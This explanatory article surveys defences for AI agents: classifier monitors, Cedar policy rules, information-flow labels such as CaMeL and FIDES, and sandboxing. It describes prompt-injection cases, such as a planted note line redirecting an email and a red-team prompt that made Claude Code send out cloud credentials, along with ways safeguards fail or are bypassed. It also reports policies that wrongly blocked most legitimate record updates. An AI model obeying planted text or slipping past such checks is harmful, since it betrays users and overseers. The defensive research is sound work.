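| Cascade with a probe as first stage | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

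The last system's first stage is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the numbers that the main model already computes as it generates text. In the earlier cascade, the first stage used about a third as much compute per exchange as the second and escalated 10% of traffic to it. If the second stage uses 1 unit per exchange, that cascade averaged 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units, mostly from the first stage. The probe uses almost no compute and escalates about 5.5% of traffic, so the average falls to roughly 0.055 units, about an eighth as much. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports a total of about 1% of the compute needed to run the main model.

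The savings are much better established than the gain in robustness. Testers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 queries against the final system. At the oldest system's rate, they would have expected 3.7, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The test questions and rewards also changed between versions. The researchers measured the 0.05% refusal rate by running the classifier in the background on a month of real traffic.

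Determined attackers have defeated filters of this kind, including earlier versions of Constitutional Classifiers.

Anthropic's newest monitor prompts Claude to assess each conversation right after answering. On Fable 5, it finds 78% of the potentially harmful conversations that a more expensive classifier flags, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false positive rate of 1%, according to Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*. Because the comparison is with another classifier, these figures don't count harmful conversations that both miss. A 1% false positive rate would be far too high for a filter that refuses requests, but this monitor only marks conversations for later review.

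### Whether one model can guard another

A common objection is that a language model cannot protect against the faults of another language model. The two may have learned from similar data and may come from the same company, as they do in auto mode. If so, they may well make the same mistakes about which actions are reasonable.

The usual reply is that the agent and the classifier have different information and different tasks. Text that redirects the agent never reaches auto mode's classifier, so it cannot mislead the classifier directly. The agent has to complete a job, while the classifier only has to decide whether one step is acceptable.

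Some evidence supports the reply. Cunningham and colleagues compared how their classifiers ranked the same set of attacks. The rankings from the probe and a separate classifier agreed less than those from two separate classifiers, and combining the probe with a classifier protected better than combining the two classifiers. The probe works from the guarded model's own internal state, so a difference in method seems to have mattered more than the use of a separate model.

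Auto mode's results partly support the objection that a classifier can share the agent's errors. The classifier's most common mistake is to read too much permission into the user's words, which is also how an overeager agent goes wrong. It missed 17% of actions that a Claude model had attempted, compared with 5.7% of synthetic ones. Shared errors would produce this gap, but the two sets also contain different kinds of action, which could explain it too. An owner should therefore measure a classifier on actions the agent has attempted, because synthetic examples may understate its miss rate.

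## Rules checked in code before an action runs

A few lines of ordinary code can enforce a rule such as "no refund above $50", so a classifier is the wrong tool for it. The code compares the amount with the limit before the refund goes out, in milliseconds and with the same result every time. Among hard mechanisms, such checks take the fewest resources to run. Writing rules that cover everything the owner wants to prevent is harder, and much of the evidence concerns how well people and models do that.

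### Constrained decoding

Code can intervene while the model is still writing its tool call. Software normally picks each token according to the model's probabilities. Constrained decoding first removes every token that would break a required format. The engineer describes the format in a schema, for example that a refund call must contain a six-digit order number, an amount in whole cents and one of four reason codes. Software turns the schema into an automaton that tracks which tokens may come next. If $V_t$ is the set of permitted tokens at step $t$ and $p_t(x)$ is the model's probability for token $x$, the software samples from:

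$$p'_t(x) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{p_t(x)}{\sum_{y \in V_t} p_t(y)} & \text{if } x \in V_t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The model cannot output a fifth reason code, whatever the prompt or an attacker's text contains. Agent-C applies the same idea to sequences of tool calls by constraining their order.

The guarantee covers only the call's form, so any six-digit order number satisfies the schema, even if the order belongs to someone else or does not exist. Masking can also force a bad answer. If the schema allows only refund calls, the software will produce one even when the model would most likely have declined to issue a refund. The schema should therefore include another option, such as a call that refers the customer to a person. The harness also has to check that the call is complete, because generation can hit its length limit halfway through.

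### One tool call from proposal to verdict

Suppose a customer asks an agent for an $80 refund on an order, and the company limits the agent to $50 per refund.

1. The model outputs a structured call with the tool's name, the order number and the amount.
2. The enforcement point, a function in the harness through which every tool call passes, holds the call. It looks up the order in the company's database and adds facts that should not come from the agent, such as which customer has signed in.
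3. The enforcement point sends a request to the decision point, which is the policy engine. The request states who is acting, what the action is, what it affects and the surrounding facts.
4. The decision point loads the current rules from the rule store, evaluates them and returns allow or deny. It has no access to the refund tool.
5. The enforcement point either runs the tool or gives the agent a refusal with a reason. It records the request and the verdict in a log.

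The decision point cannot issue refunds, so testers can run it on thousands of logged requests and compare its verdicts with the correct ones.

### A refund limit written in Cedar

Cedar is a language for authorisation rules that Amazon Web Services (AWS) created. As *AutoCedar* (2026) explains, each Cedar rule has an effect (permit or forbid), a scope that restricts the principal, action and resource, and optional conditions. The principal is whoever is acting. The company's limit could look like this:

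```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"refunds",
  action == Action::"issueRefund",
  resource is Order
)
when {
  context.amountCents > 0 &&
  context.amountCents <= 5000 &&
  context.amountCents <= resource.paidCents &&
  resource.customer == context.signedInCustomer
};

forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"issueRefund",
  resource is Order
)
when { resource.fraudHold };
```

Cedar allows a request only if at least one permit rule applies and no forbid rule does. The $80 request fails the permit rule's second condition, so Cedar denies it. Denial is the default, so neither rule has to prohibit large refunds. If a developer later adds a tool for issuing store credit and forgets to write a rule for it, the agent can't use the tool. The forbid rule keeps orders under a fraud hold blocked even if someone adds a second permit with a higher limit for loyal customers.

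Security specialists from AWS and the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, call default deny the most critical architectural pattern for agents, according to Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control*. Default deny here means blocking every tool call that no rule explicitly allows. They suggest writing the rules in Cedar or in Rego, the language used by the Open Policy Agent engine. AWS developed Cedar and so has an interest in recommending it, but the argument for default deny doesn't depend on the choice of language.

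Default deny applies when the engine works and finds no matching permission. The engine can also crash or fail to answer, and then the enforcement point has to fail closed:

```
try:
    verdict = policy_engine.decide(request, timeout_seconds=1)
except Exception:
    verdict = "deny"

if verdict == "allow":
    result = issue_refund(order, amount)
else:
    result = "Refused. Offer to refer the customer to a colleague."
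```

The agent can't issue refunds while the engine is down. Cedar also ignores any rule whose evaluation causes an error, such as a missing attribute. Ignoring a permit rule leads to a denial, but ignoring a forbid rule can let an action through. Cedar's validator catches most of these errors in advance by checking every name in a rule against a schema of the application. The most important limits still belong in the permit rule's conditions, where an error leads to a denial.

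### Who writes the rules

People can write good rules for a small set of actions that they understand well. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes a language in which each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, a rule could run before any money transfer and pause for the user's approval unless the recipient is a verified family member. With hand-written rules, a household-robot agent carried out none of the hazardous tasks in the test, such as pouring water onto a laptop, but its success on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%.

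Checking the conditions took between 1.1 and 2.8 milliseconds on average, in runs that lasted about 10 to 25 seconds. At that speed, checking all 200,000 calls that the coding agent in the earlier example makes in a year would take less than ten minutes of computing time.

The rules performed worse when OpenAI's o1 model wrote them after seeing a tenth of the risky cases. For the robot, 95.56% of blocks were justified (precision), but the rules caught only 70.96% of risky cases (recall). By that figure, they missed 29% of risky cases even though the check itself was deterministic. The paper also says the rules stopped 95.56% of risky cases, which conflicts with its recall figure, so the true miss rate is uncertain.

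Some of the rules were flawed. A rule about lit candles didn't check whether the robot was holding one. A rule against dangerous pouring banned all pouring, including watering plants. For the coding agent, some rules recognised only the sensitive files in the model's examples and missed similar ones.

#### Rules for each task

Another weakness of a fixed set of rules is that what an agent should be allowed to do depends on its task. An agent asked to summarise a user's email doesn't need to send any, but the next user may ask it to send a reply. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) has a language model write a new policy for every task, and code then checks each tool call against that policy. The code checks forbid rules before allow rules and blocks any call that matches neither.

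The agent may discover that it needs more tools. If a user asks it to work through a to-do list, for instance, it has to read the list before anyone knows what the work involves. The model can then propose a new policy, but by that point it may have read an attacker's text. Progent therefore compares the policies with a solver, a program that decides whether logical formulas can hold. If $A(P)$ is the set of tool calls that policy $P$ allows, the new policy $P'$ takes effect automatically only when:

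$$A(P') \subseteq A(P)$$

Any change that adds a permission needs a person's approval or a setting that allows it, so an attacker cannot widen the agent's permissions just by misleading the model.

On AgentDojo, a collection of tests for prompt injection, Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%, and on another benchmark, ASB, from 70.3% to 3.9%. But in these tests Shi and colleagues assumed a careless user who approved every expansion. The results are therefore evidence that GPT-4o usually wrote sensible policies. They provide little evidence about the solver's guarantee, which matters only when someone refuses a bad expansion. The initial policy alone cut the AgentDojo rate to 2.5%. Only 6% of updates on AgentDojo needed approval, so a person could realistically review them.

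*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent, like other monitors, is only as effective as its policies. Progent cannot stop an attack that makes a shopping agent favour one product among several valid choices, and it does not check what the agent writes to the user.

#### Rules from the agent's existing instructions

Many companies have written instructions for their agents, and a model can translate these into rules. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, generate a Cedar schema from the agent's tool descriptions and ask Gemini 3 Pro to draft the rules. Cedar's own software checks each draft for syntax errors, contradictions and rules that have no effect. Another model then compares the draft with the original instructions. If either check finds a problem, Gemini tries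 again. Once the rules are in use, the harness blocks an action if the rule check itself fails.

The test used an 88-rule policy for agents that work with medical records. Another research team had already programmed 23 of those rules by hand, and its agents never broke them. Mondl and colleagues checked the records of those agents' runs against their Cedar policies. In 42 of 49 runs with manipulative prompts, the agent had attempted something the policies forbade. Some of the additional rules came from the other team's program code instead of the written policy, but the result still shows that a violation rate of zero means little when it covers only a quarter of the rules.

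More worryingly, on ordinary tasks the Cedar policies blocked between 94% and 100% of the runs in which the agent tried to change a record, depending on the tools the agent had. Two of the rules that blocked calls most often required the agent to restate the patient's identity and obtain confirmation before each change. These rules may well be sensible, and the agents might have complied after a refusal, but in a replay they had no chance to respond. Mondl and colleagues measured how much of the policy the rules covered, not whether the agent could still do its job. A hospital that installed these policies untested might find that its agent could no longer update anything. The researchers warn that developers tend to switch off protections that are too restrictive.

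### The verifier tax and a contrary result

Two studies of customer-service agents seem to disagree about whether blocking forbidden actions helps. In *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), a monitor stopped up to 94% of unsafe actions, but agents rarely finished a task both safely and correctly. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) found that checks before an action raised the share of tasks completed. Both used versions of τ-bench, in which an agent serves simulated customers of an airline or a shop, but differences in their designs explain much of the conflict.

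| | Sah and colleagues | Reddy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What checks the action | The agent's own model, with a different prompt | Code that reads the database |
| After repeated refusals | The action runs after the third refusal in a row | The action stays blocked |
| Agent's model | GPT-OSS-20B or GLM-4-9B | GPT-4o mini, with a smaller test of GPT-5.2 |
| Overall success, without and with the check | 4.9–28.7% → 5.5–25.3% | 29.6% → 42.0% |
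| Success with no violation on the way | 0–2.6% → 0–4.7% | Not measured |

The verifier in Sah and colleagues' study was therefore soft enforcement, so the result is weak evidence about rules in code. The verifier also did not reduce safe successes, because there were almost none to begin with. The overhead that the study measured directly was token use, which was 2.0 to 2.8 times as high with the verifier and an added planning step. The 94% figure comes from one model in the shop. Letting an action through after three refusals made little difference, since it happened in fewer than 1.5% of the episodes with a verifier.

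Most of the violations in the shop involved invented data. GPT-OSS-20B used identifiers or other details with no basis in the retrieved records in 93.7% of episodes. The verifier was poorly suited to preventing this because its prompt required it to approve every customer search, even for a made-up customer. Taken literally, the audit's strict definition could also count an order number that the customer had typed as a violation, which might explain part of the near-zero scores.

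Code is much better suited to the problem that Reddy and colleagues studied. The airline's tools carried out any well-formed request, even one that broke company policy, and returned no error. In 78% of the failures with GPT-4o mini, the database ended up wrong although no tool had reported a problem. The researchers wrote four small programs, called gates, to compare each proposed change with the policy and the current database. If a customer falsely claimed to qualify for a cancellation, the gate checked the booking and blocked the cancellation. In one such task, agents succeeded in all 16 attempts with the gates and at most once in 16 without them.

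Blocking raised the score here because the forbidden change was often why the task failed. When the right outcome is to leave a booking alone, refusing to cancel it is most of what the task requires. On tasks where a gate stopped something, success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. The gain on other tasks was small enough to be due to chance. The probability of completing the same task all five times rose from 8% to 26%. A repetition with new random seeds produced nearly the same overall gain.

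All 161 of the cancellation gate's blocks were correct, but only 2 of the baggage gate's 42 were. In the shop, where the tools already refused forbidden requests, a different set of gates added nothing, and successes fell from 40 to 37 out of 64, largely because of a bug in one gate. The researchers also tested the airline gates on the same tasks they had used to write them, so the gain might be smaller on new tasks. With GPT-5.2, success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but nobody has repeated that test.

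The studies share one measure, overall success. The model verifier changed it little, and the gates raised it by about 12 percentage points. Neither study tried both kinds of check on the same agent, so some of the difference may come from the models and tasks. The second study also had a weaker standard for success, because it checked only the final state of the database. An agent could skip an identity check, make the right change and still pass.

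Gates are most likely to help where a tool silently accepts forbidden changes and the database contains the facts needed to recognise them. Each gate needs its own measured false block rate. In this design, if a gate crashes, the action goes ahead. An owner should change this before using the design for refunds.

### How checks in code fail

Default deny blocks actions that no rule permits, but it does not catch a rule that permits too much because a condition is missing. If the Cedar rule did not require a positive amount, a refund of -$500 would satisfy the $50 limit, and a payment program that does not check for negative amounts might charge the customer. Test requests should therefore include unexpected values, such as negative amounts, as well as large ones.

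Arguments the model invents are harder to catch because they can have the right format and pass every numerical limit. The Cedar rule avoids one version of this problem by taking the customer's identity from the login system. If the agent supplied both the order number and the customer's name, the rule would only check that the agent's two claims matched. Sah and colleagues propose that code should reject any identifier that did not appear in an earlier tool result. They have not tested this, and a working version would also have to accept details the customer gave.

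#### Harm from several permitted actions

Twenty refunds of $50 each satisfy the Cedar rule, although together they cost $1,000. Dantas and colleagues note that the guarantees of runtime monitors cover only single steps or short sequences. Cedar is stateless, meaning that it keeps no memory between requests, so the harness has to keep the running total and include it in each one. The permit rule then needs another condition, here for a daily limit of $500:

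```
context.refundedTodayCents + context.amountCents <= 50000
```

A monitor with memory, like Schneider's automaton, can keep the total itself. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes one that calculates the new state before the tool runs and stores it only if the rules allow the call. With either arrangement, the harness must finish checking and recording one refund before it starts on the next. Otherwise, two simultaneous requests could both be checked against the same old total and pass. Rule languages with built-in memory are at an early stage. Dogwood, for example, adds conditions about past events to rules derived from Cedar, but *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) describes Dogwood's interpreter as not meant for production.

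A running total is enough to enforce a spending limit, but a rule about information has to track where the information is copied. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that may upload status reports to an outside site but must not send the company's inventory there. If the agent copies the inventory into a report and then uploads the report, a rule that checks only file names will allow both steps. Tether gives every file a sensitivity label and copies the label along with the contents, so the agent can no longer upload the report once it has copied the inventory into it.

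#### Effects that the tool call does not reveal

A refund call's arguments show its effect, but a call to run a Python script might show only the script's name. Like Caper, Tether therefore tries out each command in isolation. It uses a disposable copy of the file system, records the command's requests to the operating system, and holds back any network requests. Caper uses a language model to judge the effects, whereas Tether applies written rules and keeps the changes only if every recorded action satisfies them.

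On two benchmarks for coding agents, Tether blocked every attack within its scope and wrongly stopped 2.3% and 5.0% of harmless runs. Some false blocks are unavoidable in this design because Tether treats a script that reads one file and then writes another as passing information between them, even if it doesn't. The scope excludes attacks that break no rule about files, networks or privileges, and actions whose effects Tether cannot trace. For example, Tether can block a database query outright but cannot follow data through it.

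The easier remedy is to replace the general tool with a narrow one, if the agent's work allows it. A refund function that accepts only an order number and an amount allows far fewer actions that a rule could miss than a command line does.

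## Keeping untrusted data out of the agent's decisions

A narrow tool limits what an agent can do, but planted text can still influence how the agent uses it. Suppose a user asks an assistant to email a contract to the address in a meeting note, and one of the people who can edit the note has added a line telling the assistant to send the salary list to a different address. If the assistant obeys, it makes an ordinary call to its email tool, and a rule that allows emails with attachments will allow it. A stricter rule, such as "send only to colleagues", would also block the contract if the right recipient works elsewhere.

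The one fact the rule lacks is whether the user or the note determined the document and the address. An ordinary agent loses this information because the model receives the request and the note as one sequence of text. Several newer designs preserve it. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) states their common aim: once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger a consequential action.

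### A planner and a quarantined reader

In 2023 the software developer Simon Willison proposed dividing the work between two models, an arrangement that researchers call the dual LLM pattern. The planner can call tools but never reads untrusted text. The quarantined reader reads untrusted text but has no tools. The contract request then goes as follows:

1. The planner receives the user's request and asks the harness to open the note.
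2. The harness stores the note in a variable and gives the planner only the variable's name, `note_1`.
3. The planner asks the reader to find the email address in `note_1`. The harness stores the answer as `address_1`.
4. The planner calls the email tool with the contract and `address_1`. The harness fills in the real address just before it runs the call.

The planted line never reaches the planner, so it cannot make the planner attach the salary list or send a second email. It can still make the reader return the attacker's address, and the contract would then go to the attacker. Constrained decoding would not prevent this, because the attacker's address is also a valid email address.

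### CaMeL: the plan as a program

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), also records where each value came from. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, the planner turns the user's request into a program in a restricted form of Python. In simplified form, the program for the contract might be:

```
note = read_note("Meeting with Dana")
address = ask_reader("Find the email address", note)
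contract = get_file("contract.pdf")
send_email(to=address, attachment=contract)
```

An interpreter runs the program and calls the tools. It tags each value, so `address` carries a record that it came from the note. Before the interpreter sends the email, it runs a policy that checks the tags.

The policy might require every recipient's address to come from the user or the company directory. This would block both the attacker's address and the correct one, since both come from the same note. The user would then have to confirm the address. If the owner drops the requirement to avoid this interruption, CaMeL still prevents the note from adding actions, but the contract can go to the wrong person.

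CaMeL also cannot carry out requests such as "do whatever the note asks", because its plan cannot depend on what the tools return (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, 2026). Its guarantee relies on a correct interpreter, and *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which proposes a rival system, reports that CaMeL's implementation did not track every influence of untrusted data.

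### FIDES: labels on data

FIDES lets the planner choose each step after it has the results of earlier ones. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe how it gives every piece of data two labels. The integrity label $I$ is either trusted or untrusted. The confidentiality label $R$ is the set of people who may read the data. If the agent derives $z$ from $x$ and $y$, then $z$ is trusted only if both sources are, and its readers are:

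$$R(z) = R(x) \cap R(y)$$

The second rule can prevent leaks even when there is no attacker. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives the example of Alex, who asks an agent to answer his email. Priya has sent him sales figures, and Marco has asked about them. A reply based on both messages may be read only by people allowed to read both, {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so the agent cannot send it to Marco without approval.

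The conversation has a label too, which combines the labels of everything the planner has read. FIDES hides a tool's result in a variable only if reading it would make the conversation's label more restrictive. The planner can pass the variable to a tool, query it through a quarantined reader, or open it and accept tighter limits on later calls. A yes-or-no answer from the reader carries only one bit of untrusted information, so the owner may decide to let the planner act on it.

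FIDES checks two main policies before a tool runs. The trusted-action policy allows a call only if the decision to make it and every argument the owner considers important came from trusted data. The permitted-flow policy lets the agent send data only to people who have permission to read it.

Suppose the contract's permitted readers are Dana, Lee and the user, and the note gives Lee's address. The address is untrusted, so the call fails the trusted-action policy if that policy covers recipients. It passes the permitted-flow policy, whereas a call with an outside attacker's address fails both. Kolluri and colleagues let an agent send data if either policy is satisfied, which would allow the email to Lee and block the one to the attacker. However, if someone replaces Lee's address in the note with Dana's, the permitted-flow policy still allows the email, because the labels don't establish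 which permitted reader should receive the contract.

The confidentiality guarantee also has an exact limit. Costa and colleagues show that FIDES can enforce a property called explicit secrecy. Let $g$ be the combined effect of the tool calls in one run. If two sets of stored data, $d_1$ and $d_2$, have the same public part, then applying $g$ must leave them with the same public part:

$$d_1 =_{\text{public}} d_2 \;\Rightarrow\; g(d_1) =_{\text{public}} g(d_2)$$

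These calls therefore never copy a secret into a public place. But an outsider may still learn something about a secret from which calls the agent makes. If an agent emails a supplier only when a secret budget exceeds $1 million, the email reveals that the budget is above that amount, even if its text doesn't mention the budget. Preventing such leaks would require noninterference, the hyperproperty discussed earlier. Costa and colleagues consider it too restrictive, because it would essentially stop the agent from writing anything public after reading a secret.

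Planted text can also corrupt the content of a permitted message. In a summary task, one of the emails could make the reader produce an empty summary, and FIDES would send that summary unless the policy also required trusted content. The guarantees depend on correct labels and trustworthy tools, and do not cover ordinary mistakes, such as the planner attaching last year's contract.

### Completed tasks, tokens and delay

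Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, which has 97 user tasks in four simulated settings. They counted 152 successful attacks against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES without its policy checks, and none with the checks. Under AgentDojo's own scoring, three attacks succeeded with the checks on, but the researchers did not consider these successes real. For all the designs, they did not count an attack as successful if it only altered some text or if the policy allowed the resulting action. The zero therefore means that no attack broke a policy, though planted text could still have had some effect.

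The checks greatly reduced the number of completed tasks. Averaged over the four settings, the ordinary agent completed 84% of tasks without checks and 42% with them, while FIDES completed 50% with them. The loss depends on the type of work, because the right next step depended on untrusted data only 5% of the time in office tasks, compared with 44% in banking. Many banking tasks required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which is what the policy is meant to prevent.

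Kolluri and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, argue that this comparison is unfair to FIDES. An agent without such checks often needs a person to approve each consequential action, so they also counted approvals. They built Prudentia, a version of FIDES that gives the planner information about labels and policies and lets it ask the user to vouch for a piece of data. If a to-do list contains ten items, the user can approve the list once instead of approving ten actions. The table shows their AgentDojo results with GPT-5.

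| Agent | Tasks completed without any approval | Tasks completed with unlimited approvals | Approvals across all completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with approval of every consequential call | 35.1% | 72.3% | 52 |
| Ordinary, with labels and policy checks | 43.4% | 72.3% | 40 |
| FIDES | 57.1% | 78.9% | 41 |
| Prudentia | 72.7% | 80.0% | 7 |

The results in the last two columns are optimistic because the researchers did not test real users and assumed that people would approve legitimate actions and reject malicious ones. Prudentia also needs a capable model. With GPT-4o, it completed 42.5% of tasks without approval, while FIDES completed 50.3%.

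The extra processing is affordable for many uses. With GPT-4o, the average cost per task in the four settings ranged from 0.4 to 1.1 cents for the ordinary agent with labels, 1.5 to 3.3 cents for FIDES and 3.9 to 6.3 cents for Prudentia. Kolluri and colleagues did not record the delay, but the number of turns is a rough substitute. On banking tasks with GPT-4.1, it rose from 2.6 for the ordinary agent to 5.7 for FIDES.

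According to *Kairos*, CaMeL's own paper reported that it used about 2.8 times the input tokens and 2.7 times the output tokens of an ordinary agent. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) gives nearly the same figures for the median AgentDojo task. The delay may be a bigger problem. *ToolFence* (2026) measured an average of 81.7 seconds per task with CaMeL and 6.3 seconds without a defence, and attributes the difference to repeated model calls while CaMeL writes and runs its program. *The LLMbda Calculus* reran CaMeL on the 16 banking tasks. CaMeL completed 37.5% of them with its policies on, about half its rate with them off. These last two papers propose competing systems, so an owner should repeat the measurements on their own tasks.

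The newest results are for agents that use a web browser. Labelling is harder there because one page can contain a shop's own text, a customer's saved card and a stranger's review. In SPIDES, the user lists trusted websites, and those sites' owners mark which parts of each page are untrusted or confidential. Zverev, Kim and colleagues (*SPIDES*, 2026) tested it with five models on 28 simulated websites. To make the test independent of the models' training, they let the attacker choose a model's output whenever the model had read untrusted content. SPIDES stopped all 56 attacks and completed 67.1% to 86.1% of the legitimate tasks, depending on the model. Against SOPGuard, which asks for approval when data moves between sites, 53.2% to 73.2% of the attacks succeeded.

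However, every element on the simulated sites had a correct label. On a trusted site, SPIDES treats unlabeled content as trusted and public, so a review that the shop forgot to label could steer the agent.

### Why few products use trust labels

As of April 2026, Wang and colleagues found eight research papers on trust labels, but none of the 21 production systems they examined offered them to users. The following month, Microsoft released FIDES as an experimental part of its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. Developers attach the labels in this version, so it does not directly contradict the survey.

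Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes an agent that handles bug reports from the public. If a malicious report causes the agent to read a secret file, the Agent Framework labels the conversation private and then blocks any public comment or asks a person to approve it. Microsoft has also worked with GitHub on experimental labels for GitHub's command-line coding agent. Coverage is incomplete in both cases. The Agent Framework fails open, treating the output of an unlabelled tool as trusted and public, so an owner should check that every source has a label.

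One explanation for the slow adoption is that labelling takes effort. Wang and colleagues argue that labels for the origin and flow of data also do not match how users think. Developers can do the labelling instead, but it is still considerable work. To connect a new set of tools through Microsoft's gateway, they must describe each tool's output, write a function that assigns its labels, and choose or write a policy.

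Another explanation is that these defences limit what agents can do. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) found that most of the 41 defences it reviewed could not support tasks in which the next step depends on what the agent reads. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* considers it unlikely that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees with current models, so its designs restrict the agent's tasks. A company that sells a general-purpose agent has a reason to avoid such restrictions.

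Kolluri and colleagues cite research in which adaptive attacks bypassed more than a dozen defences that lacked firm guarantees. Companies may therefore be wrong to expect better training to solve the problem, even though injections rarely succeeded against the latest Claude models in Trajectory Labs' tests. Prudentia's results with GPT-4o and GPT-5 suggest that better models also make labels more practical.

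Counting product features cannot show why companies left labels out. Of the possible reasons, lost capability has the strongest evidence, because several research groups have measured it. If lost capability is the main reason, adoption of labels should grow first in work where the agent rarely has to act on what it reads.

### Separating three capabilities

An owner can prevent many data thefts without labelling anything. In guidance reported by Help Net Security, AWS and SANS specialists advise against giving one agent all three of access to sensitive data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. Microsoft calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". An attacker needs the untrusted content to reach the agent, the sensitive data to steal and the external channel to receive it, so removing any one of them prevents this kind of theft.

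The owner can enforce this rule by removing a tool or an account permission, which is hard enforcement and easy to verify. As with the earlier rule about sending, the owner has to find every outside channel. Even a link that the agent displays can carry data to another site, so Microsoft suggests treating links to unapproved sites as public channels. Splitting the work between two agents adds little protection if one reads untrusted text and passes it to another that can access both sensitive data and email.

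The rule is too strict for some useful agents and too weak for others. It would forbid the assistant from handling the contract, because the assistant reads a shared note, opens a private file and sends email. It would also allow an agent with no outside channel to read a planted instruction and delete the company's files. An owner who needs all three capabilities can apply the rule to each session instead, as Microsoft does by blocking public posts only after the agent has read both untrusted and private data. For the contract, the user could type Lee's address into the request so that the assistant would not need to open the note.

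## Sandboxes, credentials and network limits

Taking a tool away from an agent removes a capability only if the agent can't get the same effect another way. A coding agent often can, because it writes and runs programs. The harness can check the command that starts a program, but not the files the program then opens or the servers it contacts. The operating system can check these because a program must send a request, known as a system call, to the kernel (the core of the operating system) each time it opens a file, starts a process or makes a network connection. The kernel applies its limits to each request, regardless of the model's output.

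These limits matter because repeated attacks are more likely to get past a model's own defenses than a single attempt. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that in one benchmark, prompt injections against Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into starting Claude Code with a malicious prompt, and the agent sent cloud credentials to an outside address in 24 of 25 runs. Because the instruction came from the user, a classifier that compares actions with the user's wishes had no mismatch to detect, but blocking unapproved addresses would have stopped the transfer.

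### What each limit guarantees

Several of these limits use a proxy, a program that relays network requests and can check or change them. The guarantees in the table hold only if the trusted parts work and are set up correctly.

| Limit | Property guaranteed | What the owner must trust | Start-up and running cost | Setup work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File and system-call limits | The process and its children use only permitted files and requests | The host computer's kernel | Very little delay | Choose the folders and requests to allow |
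| Container | The process has its own file system and cannot reach other processes | The host's kernel, which all containers share | A container has to start | Build and update an image of the software |
| Virtual machine | Code reaches only the folders and devices that the owner connects | The hypervisor, which runs virtual machines, and the processor | A second kernel has to start | Build an image; connect folders, tools and logs |
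| Narrow, short-lived credential | The holder can perform only certain operations, until the credential expires | The services that issue and check it | Occasional requests for a new one | Define the permissions for each task |
| Secret held outside the sandbox | No code in the sandbox can read or copy the secret | The proxy that adds it to requests | An extra step per request | Route every tool through the proxy |
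| Allowlist for outgoing traffic | Traffic goes only to listed destinations | The proxy or firewall, and every listed service | An extra step per connection | Find the destinations each task needs and keep the list current |

Anthropic isolates code differently across its products. The chat product runs Claude's code in a container with gVisor, an extra layer that handles system calls so that fewer reach the host's kernel. Claude Code uses the operating system's own limits. Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, runs code in a full virtual machine because its users can't be expected to judge shell commands. Anthropic says the operating system's limits add little latency and the virtual machine needs a full boot, but it gives no times, so an owner has to measure both. It also found that mature components such as hypervisors held up, while its own network proxy failed.

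### NVIDIA's minimum set

NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* comes from the company's AI red team, specialists who attack systems to find their weaknesses. They consider three controls mandatory for coding agents:

- Block network connections except to known-good destinations. This makes it much harder to steal data or take remote control of the computer.
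- Block writes outside the project folder. Some files elsewhere on a computer run automatically, so a planted change could take effect later, outside the sandbox.
- Block the agent from changing its own configuration files, wherever they are. These files can start programs outside the sandbox, so NVIDIA would let a user edit them by hand but not approve an edit by the agent.

NVIDIA also recommends giving the sandbox a separate kernel, blocking reads outside the project folder, and keeping secrets where the agent can't access them. Users can approve some exceptions, but each approval should cover a single action, because a standing approval would also cover later actions the user has not considered.

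Anthropic's experience supports the concern about configuration. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outsiders reported three flaws in Claude Code that let a project's code run before the user agreed to trust the folder. Claude Code now waits for that agreement before it processes the project's settings.

The NVIDIA list is based on the team's experience with attacks, and it leaves the user to deal with mistakes in the agent's work. For example, an agent that complies with all three controls can still delete everything in the project folder.

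### Fewer permission prompts in Claude Code

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes a sandbox in which commands can change files only in the current folder and can reach the network only through a proxy outside the sandbox. Commands that stay within these limits run without approval. In Anthropic's internal use, permission prompts fell by 84%. This figure doesn't measure accidents or attacks, but it shows that a hard limit can reduce the human attention a system needs.

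The file and network limits depend on each other. Without the network limit, an agent could send out any file it can read, which by default includes files outside the folder. Without the file limit, it could escape the sandbox by changing certain files, and then reach the network.

Anthropic's instructions for setting up the sandbox on Linux require two additional packages. A filter that blocks one type of connection between programs on the same computer is optional, so two computers with the sandbox switched on can enforce different limits.

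Claude Code can also run commands outside its sandbox, so the sandbox is hard enforcement only for commands run inside it. A process outside the sandbox decides whether to apply it to each command, and a persuasive prompt injection or a tired user's approval can lead that process to run a command without the limits.

### Credentials that an agent can use but not read

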